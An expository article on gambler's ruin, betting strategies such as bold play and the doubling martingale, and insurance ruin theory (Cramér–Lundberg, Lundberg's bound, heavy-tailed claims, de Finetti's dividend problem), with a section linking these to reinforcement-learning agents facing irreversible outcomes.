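# Gambler's ruin, Kelly betting and non-ergodic growth, and what they imply for agents that learn

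## What do a gambler, an insurer and a learning agent have in common?

Gambler's ruin is a classical problem in probability theory. A player with limited money bets repeatedly and has to leave the game when the money runs out, and the problem is to calculate how likely that is. Mathematicians have worked on it since the 1650s. Actuaries later built a theory of insurance on the same mathematics, and engineers and investors studied the related problem of how much to bet to make wealth grow. More recently, machine learning researchers have taken up the subject. Their programs improve by trying actions, and some actions do damage that no later action can repair.

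In all these cases, a reserve moves up and down, partly by chance. Ruin occurs when the reserve reaches a level, usually zero, at which play ends for good. Until then, the player usually has some control over how much to risk.

The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens set his readers this exercise in *De Rationciniis in Ludo Aleae* (1657). Players A and B start with 12 tokens each and throw three dice. When the dice total 11, A gives B a token; when they total 14, B gives A one. The first player to hold all the tokens wins. Three dice can total 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so A wins each token with probability 5/14, as Pulskamp (2009) explains in *Solution to Huygen’s Fifth Exercise*. Huygens stated without proof that the odds of A winning the match are 244,140,625 to 282,429,536,481, or roughly 1 to 1,157. Odds of 5 to 9 on each token therefore make A's ruin over the match nearly certain.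 The rules fix the stake at one token at a time, so neither player has any decisions to make during the game.

An insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums at a fairly steady rate, and pays claims whose timing and size nobody can predict. It is ruined when the claims to date exceed the starting capital plus the premiums to date. It has more to decide than the gambler, because it can raise its premiums, turn customers away, or pay a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) to carry part of the risk. With each of these protections, it gives up either customers or profit.

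*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives two examples of a learning agent that can be ruined. The first is an investor who has a starting budget, puts money into one of several securities each round, adds the payoff to the budget, and must stop when nothing remains. The second is a medical trial, where the reserve is a running score. The score rises when the medicine helps a patient and falls when it fails or harms one, and the doctors end the trial if the score falls to a threshold chosen beforehand, for example by an ethics committee. The threshold represents the amount of harm the committee will tolerate rather than a loss of money, but the same arithmetic of ruin applies.

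### Terms from probability

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Huygens imagined someone who hides three coins in one hand and seven in the other and offers a choice of hands. He valued the offer at five coins because five coins would buy the same chance in a fair game. If many people choose a hand, they take home close to five coins each on average, although each person gets either three or seven. An average over many independent copies of a process at one time is called an ensemble average.

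A random walk is a quantity that changes by a random step each round, as when A's holding goes from 12 tokens to 11, to 10, and back to 11. An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave, such as A having no tokens.

Change can be additive or multiplicative. With additive change, a player who has 100 coins, wins 50 and then loses 40 ends up with 110. With multiplicative change, a player who has 100 coins, gains 50 per cent and then loses 40 per cent goes to 150 and then to 90. These percentages come from the main example in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a coin game in which the player chooses what share of current wealth to stake on each toss. Additive losses can bring a reserve to exactly zero, as happens to A after losing 12 tokens in a row. A fortune that shrinks by 40 per cent at a time never reaches zero, though it can become too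 small to be useful.

### Terms from machine learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The agent is the program or the machine it steers. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

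Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step on the way. One policy takes a direct route of 10 steps through a crowd. A successful trip earns 90 points, but on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. Another policy takes a safe route of 20 steps and earns 80 points per trip. Destruction is an absorbing state, since a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. Unlike Huygens's players, who can see ruin approaching as their reserves dwindle, the robot works perfectly until the trip on which it is destroyed.

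The simplest setting for learning is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Riou and colleagues explain it with two medicines for one disease. Doctors treat many patients, one after another, and want to cure as many as possible. To find out which medicine is better, they must give both to enough patients. This is exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn what it does. But each patient who gets the worse medicine might have been cured by the better one.

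Regret measures this loss by comparing the agent's reward with that of the best policy, chosen with full knowledge. Suppose one medicine cures six patients in ten and another cures five in ten. Doctors who split 1,000 patients evenly between the two can expect 550 cures. If they had known from the start which was better, they could have expected 600, so their regret is 50 cures. A good learner shifts towards the better medicine as evidence comes in, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of patients, and the regret per patient falls towards zero.

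### Why trial and error needs a second try

In the medicines example, the doctors learn from early mistakes and can make up for them later, because new patients keep arriving and both medicines remain available. Most learning algorithms depend on being able to recover in this way. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error, which lets algorithms "cheerfully try all possible behaviors". Their counterexample is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

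The assumption enters the theory in several ways. Sometimes the experimenter periodically resets the agent to its starting point, like a player starting a new game of chess. Sometimes the theorist considers only environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such environments contain no real danger, and that much of reinforcement learning studies only these. Most physical systems, however, would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent, an objection that *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* had raised in 2012.

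Some theorists define regret by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues illustrate a consequence of this definition with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't know in advance which is which. If it picks the wrong one, all later actions are equally good, so its regret is zero from then on and it counts as a success under this definition.

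The same problem shows why any algorithm needs some further assumption. An agent that refuses to try an unknown action may miss Heaven, but trying it may land the agent in Hell. Designers can supply information from outside, or let the agent make its mistakes in a laboratory where someone can undo them. Plaut and colleagues doubt that the laboratory is enough, because they argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that its training did not contain. This objection is much stronger for some tasks, such as robotic surgery, than for others, such as chess.

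Here, ruin means the end of play, and catastrophe means irreversible harm that an agent's action causes, whether or not the agent has to stop. The destroyed delivery robot has suffered ruin. The surgical robot that injures a patient has caused a catastrophe, but it may be ready for the next operation within the hour.

"Ergodic" has two meanings in this report. In reinforcement learning, an environment is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other. In the theory of random processes, a process is ergodic if its time average over one long run equals its ensemble average. The two conditions are related, and a state the agent can't leave, like the robot's destruction, can break both. But in a game of multiplicative gains and losses, the two averages can differ even without such a state, and the dispute about growth and expected value starts from that difference.

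### A short chronology

- 1654: Pascal and Fermat, in *Correspondence on the Problem of Points*, worked out how two players should divide the stakes of a game that they break off early, which is a problem of expected value and does not yet involve ruin.
- 1656–1657: Pascal put the problem of the 12 tokens to Fermat, Pierre de Carcavi passed it on to Huygens in a letter of September 1656, and Huygens printed it the following year as the last exercise of his treatise.
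- 1738: Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra coin is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and valued gambles by the expected logarithm of wealth.
- 1903: The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described the claims on an insurance company as a random process in time, the starting point of ruin theory for insurers.
- 1930s: Harald Cramér, a mathematician in Stockholm, put Lundberg's theory on a rigorous footing.
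- 1956: John Kelly of Bell Laboratories showed what share of wealth a gambler with favourable odds should stake for the fastest long-run growth.
- From 2011: The physicist Ole Peters argued that economists average over parallel copies of a gamble where they should average over time, a programme that later took the name of ergodicity economics.
- From 2019: Perotto and colleagues, in *Open Problem* (2019), defined the survival bandit, a bandit problem in which the agent's rewards feed a budget and play stops when the budget runs out; Riou and colleagues offered the first solution three years later.

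### Three separate questions

This history contains three questions that people often run together: how likely ruin is, how much to stake, and which average to maximise.

A ruin calculation takes the way of playing as given. It computes the probability of ruin from the reserve, the odds and the size of the bets, but does not identify a better way to play. Huygens's exercise and Lundberg's work on insurers both have this form.

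How much a player should stake depends on the player's goal. A low probability of ruin can't be the only goal, because a player who stakes nothing avoids ruin but also gains nothing. Kelly's rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For another goal, the right stake may be larger or smaller.

Which average to maximise is a question about the goal itself, but some problems only appear to raise it. The delivery robot's problem is one of these, because an ordinary maximiser of expected return would choose the safe route given a long enough horizon. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the direct route earns about 89 points a trip on average, allowing for the chance of destruction, against 80 for the safe one, although a robot that always takes the direct route is almost sure to be destroyed eventually. The direct route looks better because these averages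 cover only a single trip. On that route the robot makes 99 successful deliveries on average before someone destroys it, so its expected total can never exceed about 8,900 points, while the safe route keeps adding 80 points every 20 steps. If the robot is to work for more than about 1,900 steps, the safe route has the higher expected return.

In the coin game, a player who stakes everything on every toss has an expected wealth that grows by 5 per cent a round, faster than with any other stake. Baumann and colleagues show that almost every such player nevertheless ends up with next to nothing. Wealth never reaches zero, so the probability of ruin in the strict sense is zero, and calculating it does not reveal the danger. A longer horizon helped with the robot, but it does not help here, because the full stake's lead in expected wealth over every smaller stake grows with the number of rounds.

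## How likely is a gambler to go broke?

Huygens published his odds for the 12-token match without explaining how he found them. The standard textbook method today works for any starting stake, target and fixed odds, and only requires comparing the player's chances before and after a single bet.

Suppose a gambler starts with i units of money and bets one unit at a time. She wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, whatever happened earlier. She stops when she has N units or nothing. Let P(i) be the probability that she reaches N units before going broke.

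### Deriving the formula

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, starts from the outcome of the first bet. If the gambler wins it, she is in the same position as someone who starts with i + 1 units, and if she loses it, she is in the position of someone who starts with i − 1. Therefore

P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1).

The two ends are known: P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1. Because p and q add up to 1, the left side equals p × P(i) + q × P(i), and rearranging gives

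P(i + 1) − P(i) = r × [P(i) − P(i − 1)], where r = q/p.

In words, each extra unit of starting money adds r times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it did. The first unit adds P(1), the second adds r × P(1), the third r² × P(1), and so on. All N additions together must come to 1. So P(i) is the sum of the first i additions divided by the sum of all N. In a fair game r is 1, every unit adds the same amount, and

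P(i) = i/N.

In a biased game the additions form a geometric series, and

P(i) = (1 − r^i)/(1 − r^N).

The probability of ruin is 1 − P(i), since the chance that the game goes on for ever is zero.

When the target is double the starting stake, the formula for a biased game simplifies to 1/(1 + r^i), so the odds of success are 1 to r^i. In Huygens's match, r is 9/5 and i is 12, which gives odds of 1 to about 1,157, in agreement with the odds he printed.

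Abraham de Moivre published a different derivation in 1711, which Grinstead and Snell describe in LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*. Two players, A and B, each have a pile of counters and always stake the top one. De Moivre gave the counters imaginary values: r for A's bottom counter, r² for the next, and so on up A's pile and then down B's. B's stake is then always worth r times A's, which offsets the difference in their chances of winning and makes every bet fair in these values. If the whole match is also fair, A's chance of winning times the value of B's counters must equal B's chance times the value of A's, and the formula follows. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Gambler's Ruin*, credit the same idea to Pascal. Probabilists now call a process like A's imaginary fortune, whose expected value after the next bet equals its value now, a martingale. The step from fair bets to a fair match needs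 a proof, and it fails for some betting schemes.

### What a small disadvantage does

With p = 0.49, a gambler who starts with 10 units has a 40 per cent chance of doubling them. If she starts with 100 units, her chance is about 2 per cent. In a fair game both chances would be 50 per cent.

The difference comes from the length of the game. Lehman and colleagues separate two influences on the gambler's money, a steady downward drift and random swings. At p = 0.49 the gambler loses an average of 0.02 units per bet, so the average total loss grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical swing grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 bets the average loss is 2 units and a typical swing is 10, so luck matters far more than the odds. After 10,000 bets the average loss would be 200 units and a typical swing 100. An attempt to double 10 units lasts about 99 bets on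 average, and an attempt to double 100 lasts about 4,800.

Roulette has a larger bias. An American wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, so a bet on red wins with probability 18/38. Lehman and colleagues consider a player who brings $500, bets $1 at a time on red, and wants to go home with $600. On a fair wheel she would succeed five times in six. On the American wheel her chance is below 1 in 37,000. Bringing more money hardly helps, because her chance can never exceed (9/10)^100, where the exponent is the number of dollars she wants to win. The same limit applies if she starts with $5 billion.

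### Playing on without a target

Many players have no target at which they would stop, which is equivalent to playing against an opponent with unlimited money. The formula covers this case if N grows without bound. When p is one half or less, the probability of ruin is 1. When p is greater than one half, r is less than 1, so r^N approaches 0 and the probability of ruin is r^i.

A gambler who is certain to go broke can still last a long time. At p = 0.49, a gambler with 10 units lasts 500 bets on average. In a fair game she is also certain to go broke, but the average time to ruin is infinite because a few games last so long.

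A gambler can be likely to go broke even when every bet has a positive expected gain. With p = 0.51 and 10 units, the probability of ruin is about 67 per cent. With 100 units it is about 2 per cent. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) uses the 10-unit game to test a method for proving bounds on the behaviour of random systems. One of its bounds shows that nearly all of the ruin happens before the gambler reaches 50 units. She has a 62 per cent chance of going broke before then, but if she does reach 50, her remaining risk is only about 14 per cent.

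A gambler who wants to keep the risk of ruin below 1 per cent needs 116 units at p = 0.51 but 12 at p = 0.6. The safety of a favourable game therefore depends on the size of the advantage and on how many losses the reserve can absorb.

Sigman applies the same formula to a simple model of an insurer that earns $1 every day and on some days pays a $2 claim. The insurer's reserve therefore rises or falls by $1 a day, like the gambler's money. Real claims vary in size, so they require a different formula.

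### Large bets and small bets

Now suppose the gambler can choose her stake. She has 10 units, wants 20, and wins each bet with probability p = 0.49. If she stakes everything at once, she has a 49 per cent chance of reaching 20, compared with 40 per cent if she bets one unit at a time.

Raising the stake has the same effect as shrinking the reserve. A gambler who tries to turn 100 units into 200 by betting 10 at a time is playing the same game as one who tries to turn 10 into 20 by betting 1 at a time. The table gives the chance of doubling 100 units with different fixed stakes.

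| Stake per bet | Chance at p = 0.49 | Chance at p = 0.51 | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 4,820 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 99 |
| 50 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 4 |
| 100 | 49.0% | 51.0% | 1 |

The pattern arises because the gambler's average gain or loss is proportional to the total amount she stakes. At p = 0.49 she loses an average of 0.02 units for each unit staked. If she starts with 10 units and stakes them all once, she ends with 9.8 on average. Since she ends with either 20 or nothing, her chance of success must be 9.8/20, or 49 per cent. With unit bets, she stakes about 99 units on average before the game ends and loses about 2 of them, so her chance is about 8/20, or 40 per cent. In an unfavourable game, the best strategy therefore puts the least money at risk in total. In a favourable game, every unit staked adds to her average final amount, so she does better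 by staking as much in total as possible, through many small bets.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in a 1965 book. They called the aggressive strategy bold play. At each turn, the gambler bets everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching a target in an unfavourable game with even stakes. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, sketches a proof based on the fact that a strategy is optimal if a player can never improve her chances by making one different bet and then going back to the strategy.

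Bold play greatly improves the chances of the roulette player who has $500 and wants $600. She first bets $100. If she loses, she bets $200 of her remaining $400, and if she loses again, she bets her last $200. Winning that bet takes her back to $400, and she bets $200 again. Her chance of reaching $600 is about 81 per cent, compared with less than 1 in 37,000 with $1 bets and 83 per cent on a fair wheel. The casino still has its advantage, and she risks losing $500 to win $100.

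Bold play is not the only optimal strategy; Siegrist constructs infinitely many others that do equally well. Its optimality also depends on the player being free to bet as much as she likes. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that under some house limits the largest permitted bet is not always the best. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why. Suppose, for example, that a player has 49 units, wants 100, and may bet at most 30. If she bets 30 and loses, she has 19, and three wins in a row take her to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. If she bets 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to 40, 70 and 100. When the chance of winning a single bet is small enough, that extra unit makes 29 the better bet.

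In a favourable game the ranking reverses. If the smallest permitted bet is one unit, timid play, which always stakes one unit, gives the best chance of reaching the target. If the casino accepts bets of any size, Siegrist shows that a player can bring her chance of success as close to certainty as she likes by making her bets small enough. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, proved that timid play remains optimal when the odds vary with the player's fortune, provided her chance of winning each bet never falls below one half.

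Timid play is slow. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a player who has 100 units, wants 200, and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Bold play, which stakes all 100 units at once, ends in one round with a 40 per cent chance of ruin. Timid play, which stakes one unit at a time, makes ruin almost impossible but takes 500 rounds on average. A player who stakes about a tenth of her current money each time finishes in about 45 rounds, with a risk of ruin of about 1 in 8,200. The theory of staking in proportion to wealth begins with Kelly.

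### Doubling after every loss

Some gamblers try to overcome bad odds by changing their stakes after wins and losses. The best-known scheme, also called the martingale, became popular in eighteenth-century France. The player bets one unit and doubles her stake after each loss. Her first win recovers all her losses and earns one more unit, and then she returns to betting one unit.

Suppose a roulette player brings 63 units, enough to cover losses of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. She wins her first bet. Next she loses 1 and wins 2, then loses 1, 2 and 4 and wins 8. After seven spins she has completed three rounds and holds 66 units. Then she loses six times in a row. This costs her 63 units and leaves her with 3, but the system requires her to bet 64 next.

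On an American wheel, the chance of six straight losses is (20/38)^6, or about 2.1 per cent in each round. On average she wins 46 units, one per round, before a round that costs her 63. Her average loss is 0.36 units per round. A larger reserve delays the losing round but increases the loss. With 1,023 units, she wins about 612 rounds on average before ten straight losses take the whole reserve, and her average loss per round rises to 0.67 units.

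With unlimited money, unlimited time and no cap on stakes, the system would work, because a win must come eventually. It would turn a series of fair bets into a certain profit. Exceptions like this are why de Moivre's step from fair bets to a fair match needs a proof. This exception disappears once the player's wealth or the casino limits the stakes.

The system gives a player a better chance of reaching a target than timid play does, but a worse chance than bold play. A player who wants to double her 63 units has about a 26 per cent chance of getting there before her first run of six losses. Her chance would be about 0.13 per cent if she played timidly, betting one unit at a time, and 47 per cent if she played boldly, staking all 63 units on a single spin.

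## How do insurers calculate the probability of ruin?

Sigman's simplified insurer pays $2 for every claim, so its reserve moves like a gambler's money. Real claims can range from a few hundred dollars for a broken window to millions for a burnt factory. Lundberg and Cramér's model allows for claims of any size at any time, and most research on ruin still starts from it.

### The Cramér–Lundberg model

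An insurer starts with capital u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Its reserve at time t is

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t)),

where X₁, X₂ and so on are the claims and N(t) is the number of claims up to time t. Claims arrive at random at an average rate of λ per unit of time, and the chance of a new claim does not depend on when the last one came (a Poisson process). Their sizes are independent draws from one distribution with mean m. Ruin occurs when the reserve first falls below zero, and ψ(u) is the probability that this ever happens.

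Claims cost λm per unit of time on average. If the premium rate is no higher than that, ruin is certain, as Albrecher and Thonhauser explain in *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance*. Insurers therefore charge more, and *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) writes the premium rate as

c = (1 + θ)λm.

The margin θ is called the safety loading. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026), which concerns claims over PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, treats loadings between 12.5 and 20 per cent as realistic.

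A premium loading gives an insurer little protection if it has no initial capital. With a loading of θ, the probability of ruin is then 1/(1 + θ), a classical result that *Exact solution of the ruin problem in the Cramér–Lundberg with proportional investments* (2026) restates. For a loading of 20 per cent this is 83 per cent, whatever the distribution of claim sizes. The probability is so high because the first few claims often arrive before the premiums have built up a reserve.

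A company can be ruined in this model without going bankrupt. *On the distribution of the surplus prior and at ruin* points out that the capital u is the money a company is willing to risk on one branch of its business, and the company may be able to cover a small deficit from elsewhere. Some actuaries therefore study "Parisian" ruin, which occurs only if the reserve stays negative for long enough. The basic model instead stops the first time the reserve becomes negative, much as the gambler's game stops when the money runs out.

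### Lundberg's bound

De Moivre solved the gambler's problem by assigning the gambler's counters artificial values that made an unfair game fair. The same method works for the insurer. We give a reserve of size U the weight e^(−rU), for some positive number r. The weight is close to zero when the reserve is large, equals 1 when the reserve is zero, and exceeds 1 when the insurer is in deficit.

As time passes, premiums shrink the weight and claims increase it. Let M(r) be the expected value of e^(rX) for a single claim X. Over a period of length t, the expected weight is multiplied by

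exp{t[λ(M(r) − 1) − cr]}.

The adjustment coefficient R is the positive value of r for which the square bracket is zero:

λ(M(R) − 1) = cR.

With this choice the two effects cancel, so the weight is a martingale, like the imaginary fortune in de Moivre's argument. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) uses the same martingale for a model in which the reserve also has small continuous fluctuations.

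Now follow many copies of the insurer, and stop each one at ruin or at time t, whichever comes first. The average weight at the start is e^(−Ru), and it is still e^(−Ru) when the copies stop. Every ruined copy has a negative reserve and therefore a weight above 1. The surviving copies have positive weights too, so the ruined ones can't make up a larger share of all the copies than e^(−Ru). This holds for every t, however large, which gives Lundberg's bound:

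ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

The gambler who plays against an unlimited opponent is a special case. Her probability of ruin, (q/p)^i, equals e^(−Ri) with R = ln(p/q). This formula is exact because she loses one unit at a time and so can't fall below zero. The claim that ruins an insurer usually takes its capital below zero, and the bound doesn't account for how far.

For one distribution of claims the size of the jump is easy to work out. If claims are exponential, the probability that a claim exceeds x is e^(−x/m), and a claim that has already used up the reserve exceeds it by an amount that again has mean m and the same distribution. The average weight at ruin is then exactly 1 + θ, and dividing the bound by this number gives the exact probability:

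ψ(u) = e^(−Ru)/(1 + θ), where R = θ/[(1 + θ)m].

If the mean claim is the unit of money and the loading is 20 per cent, R is 1/6. *Exact solution of the ruin problem* uses reserves of 13 to 18 average claims in its numerical examples. An insurer with a reserve of 15 has a 7 per cent chance of eventual ruin, and one with a reserve of 100 has a chance of about 5 in 100 million.

Regulators usually limit the probability of ruin in a single year instead. The European Union's insurance rules, Solvency II, cap this probability at 0.5 per cent, according to *Hybrid Risk Processes* (2025). An insurer that ran this risk every year, independently of the years before, would have a 39 per cent chance of ruin within a century. With a reserve of 31, the formula for exponential claims gives a 0.5 per cent chance of ruin over all time.

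### One very large claim

Lundberg's bound requires M(r) to be finite for some positive r. The factor e^(rX) grows exponentially with claim size, so the probability of large claims must fall at least exponentially to keep the average finite. If losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, M(r) is infinite for every positive r and no adjustment coefficient exists.

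Teugels (1982), in *Large Claims in Insurance Mathematics*, gives the example of fire insurance for wooden houses in Scandinavia, where most fires are small but a burning house occasionally sets light to the surrounding forest and threatens other houses. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a claim larger than x falls like a power of x. A lower power, called the tail index, means more frequent extreme claims.

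Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin with special emphasis on the possibility of large claims*, found what replaces the exponential decay. A rough argument leads to their formula. Suppose the reserve follows its average course and grows by θλm per unit of time. At every moment there is a small chance that one claim larger than the whole reserve arrives. Adding up these chances while the reserve grows from u without limit gives

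ψ(u) ≈ [1/(θm)] × ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from u to infinity.

The integral is called the integrated tail of the claim distribution. The formula becomes accurate as u grows for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions in which a very large total almost always results from one very large term.

For a comparison with the exponential insurer, keep the mean claim at 1 and the loading at 20 per cent, but let claims follow a Pareto distribution of the Lomax type with tail index 2, so that P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x)². The integrated tail is 1/(1 + u), and the probability of ruin is approximately

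5/(1 + u).

With a reserve of 100, this gives a ruin probability of about 5 per cent, a million times the figure for exponential claims. It is an approximation for large reserves, and with no reserve it gives a probability of 5, which is impossible. It also ignores ruin caused by several large claims together. Solving the model numerically for a reserve of 100 gives a probability closer to 7 per cent.

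The two insurers collect the same premiums and pay the same average amount per claim. About 1 in 10,000 of the Pareto claims is larger than 100, compared with about 4 in 10^44 of the exponential claims.

The two insurers also tend to fail in different ways. If the insurer with exponential claims fails from a reserve of 100, the most likely cause is a long spell in which claims are about 20 per cent more frequent and about 20 per cent larger than usual. Such a spell takes around 500 claims to exhaust the reserve, which gives the managers time to react. When the insurer with Pareto claims fails, its reserve has typically been growing as planned until a single claim exceeds it.

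Extra capital reduces the risk of ruin much less when claims are Pareto-distributed. To bring the probability of eventual ruin down to 1 per cent, the insurer with exponential claims needs a reserve of about 27, and the insurer with Pareto claims needs about 500, even by the optimistic approximation. Teugels made a similar comparison for insurers whose premiums are twice their expected claims, and found that they needed reserves of 7.9 and 69.4. He also showed that with Pareto-type claims a larger reserve partly postpones ruin instead of preventing it.

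Reinsurance can restore the exponential decay. If a reinsurer pays the part of any claim above a fixed amount, the insurer's loss on each claim is capped, M(r) is finite again, and an adjustment coefficient exists as long as the premiums left after paying the reinsurer exceed the insurer's expected share of the claims. A higher cap gives a smaller coefficient. The insurer must first recognise which business needs this protection. Teugels reports that an actuary told him large claims did not exist because his company reinsured its dangerous portfolios, although the company identified those portfolios by watching for large claims.

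An insurer can also create a heavy tail by investing its reserve. *Exact asymptotics of the ruin probability in the Sparre Andersen model* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that always keeps 90 per cent of its reserve in a risky asset with an average return of 15 per cent and a volatility of 40 per cent. The probability of ruin then falls only in proportion to u^(−1.16), so doubling the capital u reduces it by a little more than half. A larger reserve puts more money in the risky asset, which makes the losses in a bad market larger too. Extra capital therefore gives much less protection against this multiplicative risk than against additive claims of moderate size.

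### What if the premium is wrong?

All these formulas assume that the claim rate and the distribution of claim sizes are known. *Some continuity estimates for ruin probability and other ruin-related quantities* (2025) notes that in practice they usually aren't, and derives limits on how far an approximation can shift the probability of ruin, which can be a long way. The table shows what happens to the insurer with exponential claims and a reserve of 100 if it sets its premiums for a mean claim of 1 and a loading of 20 per cent, but the true mean is higher.

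| True mean claim | True loading | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 5 in 100 million |
| 1.05 | 14.3% | 6 in 1 million |
| 1.10 | 9.1% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1.15 | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 1.20 | 0% | 100% |

An error of 5 per cent in the mean claim multiplies the probability of ruin by more than 100. R is multiplied by the reserve u in the exponent, so a larger reserve lowers the calculated probability but makes it more sensitive, in relative terms, to an error in R. *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) develops margins of error for ruin probabilities estimated from an insurer's own data. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) lists several recent contributions, including a 2025 study by Averhoff and Thøgersen of the Cramér–Lundberg model with unknown parameters.

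Uncertainty about the parameters also puts a floor under the probability of ruin. Let ε be the probability that premiums do not cover expected claims. If they do not, ruin is certain at any level of capital. Therefore

ψ(u) = ε + (1 − ε) × (average probability of ruin if premiums do cover expected claims),

and ψ(u) can never be less than ε. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, derive this for exponential claims whose mean is itself a random quantity, drawn once at the start and never observed directly. As u grows, the probability of ruin tends to ε instead of zero.

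Suppose the insurer in the table believes that the mean claim is 1 but allows a 1 per cent chance that it is 1.25. Its probability of ruin is then just over 1 per cent, about 200,000 times the figure in the first row, and doubling the reserve makes almost no difference. The decline towards the floor can also be slow. In one of Albrecher and colleagues' examples, the part of the probability above the floor shrinks only in proportion to 1/u, because premiums may turn out to exceed expected claims by very little.

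An insurer can avoid the floor if it can rule out the loss-making cases. Albrecher and colleagues show that if every possible value of the mean claim leaves some minimum margin, the probability of ruin again falls exponentially, at least as fast as for the worst possible value. It is therefore safer to calculate with the worst credible mean than with the best estimate, though it is hard to know that nothing worse is possible.

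The floor also assumes that the insurer never changes its premiums. With a true mean of 1.25 and a premium rate of 1.2 per claim, it loses an average of 0.05 per claim, so a reserve of 100 lasts for about 2,000 claims. After 400 claims, the observed average would typically be within about 0.06 of 1.25, far enough from 1 to reveal the mistake. An insurer that checks its claims and can raise its premiums therefore has a good chance of surviving. Checking works less well for the Pareto claims above, because their variance is infinite, so their average settles slowly, and an insurer may see no very large claim for years.

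The effect of uncertainty depends on how long an unfavourable state lasts. In the model of Albrecher and colleagues, an unlucky insurer stays in the bad state for ever. In *A ruin model with a resampled environment*, Constantinescu, Delsing and colleagues (2019) let the claim rate, claim sizes and premiums change at random times, each time drawing a new set from a fixed list. They obtained an exponential bound like Lundberg's. Bad periods give way to good ones in this model, so capital can carry the insurer through, provided that premiums cover claims on average over all the periods.

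### De Finetti's dividend problem

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti objected to using the probability of ruin to measure an insurer's success. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, the reserve of an insurer that avoids ruin grows without limit. No real company lets its reserve grow this way, because its shareholders want some of the money.

De Finetti proposed maximising the expected value of dividends paid before ruin, with later payments discounted. Each payment lowers the reserve and brings ruin closer. He solved the problem for a company that gains or loses one unit in each period, like a gambler who bets one unit at a time. Under the best policy, called a barrier, the company pays out any reserve above some level b and otherwise pays nothing.

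A barrier makes eventual ruin certain. The reserve never exceeds b, so b losses in a row are always enough to ruin the company. The chance of such a run may be tiny, but it never changes, so a run is certain to happen over an unlimited period.

Suppose the company wins one unit with probability 0.6 each round and otherwise loses one, and its shareholders value a payment 1 per cent less for each round of delay. The best barrier is then 9 units. If the company starts with 9 units and never pays a dividend, its probability of ruin is 2.6 per cent. If it pays out everything above 9, ruin is certain and comes after about 517 rounds on average. Shareholders who discount by only 0.1 per cent a round would set the barrier at 21 units, and the company would last about 75,000 rounds on average. A lower discount rate postpones ruin, but at any positive rate the barrier is finite and ruin is certain.

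Hans Gerber showed in 1969 that the best dividend policy in the Cramér–Lundberg model may consist of several bands of reserve levels, where the insurer pays dividends in some bands and not in others, though for exponential claims it reduces to a single barrier. Albrecher and Thonhauser note that a single barrier is also optimal for Pareto claims.

Whether the certainty of ruin counts against de Finetti's criterion depends on who bears the loss. Shareholders who have received large dividends may be content to let the company fail in the distant future, but the criterion ignores the policyholders whose claims then go unpaid. Dudziak and Schmidli (2025), in *Stochastic Control of Dividends with a Drawdown Penalty*, say that strategies that always end in ruin could cause problems with the regulator, and that barrier strategies are hardly ever seen in practice. Their model caps the company's dividend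 rate and adds a penalty when the reserve falls too far below its previous peak. The best strategy is then to pay dividends either at the maximum rate or not at all, depending on the state of the reserve.

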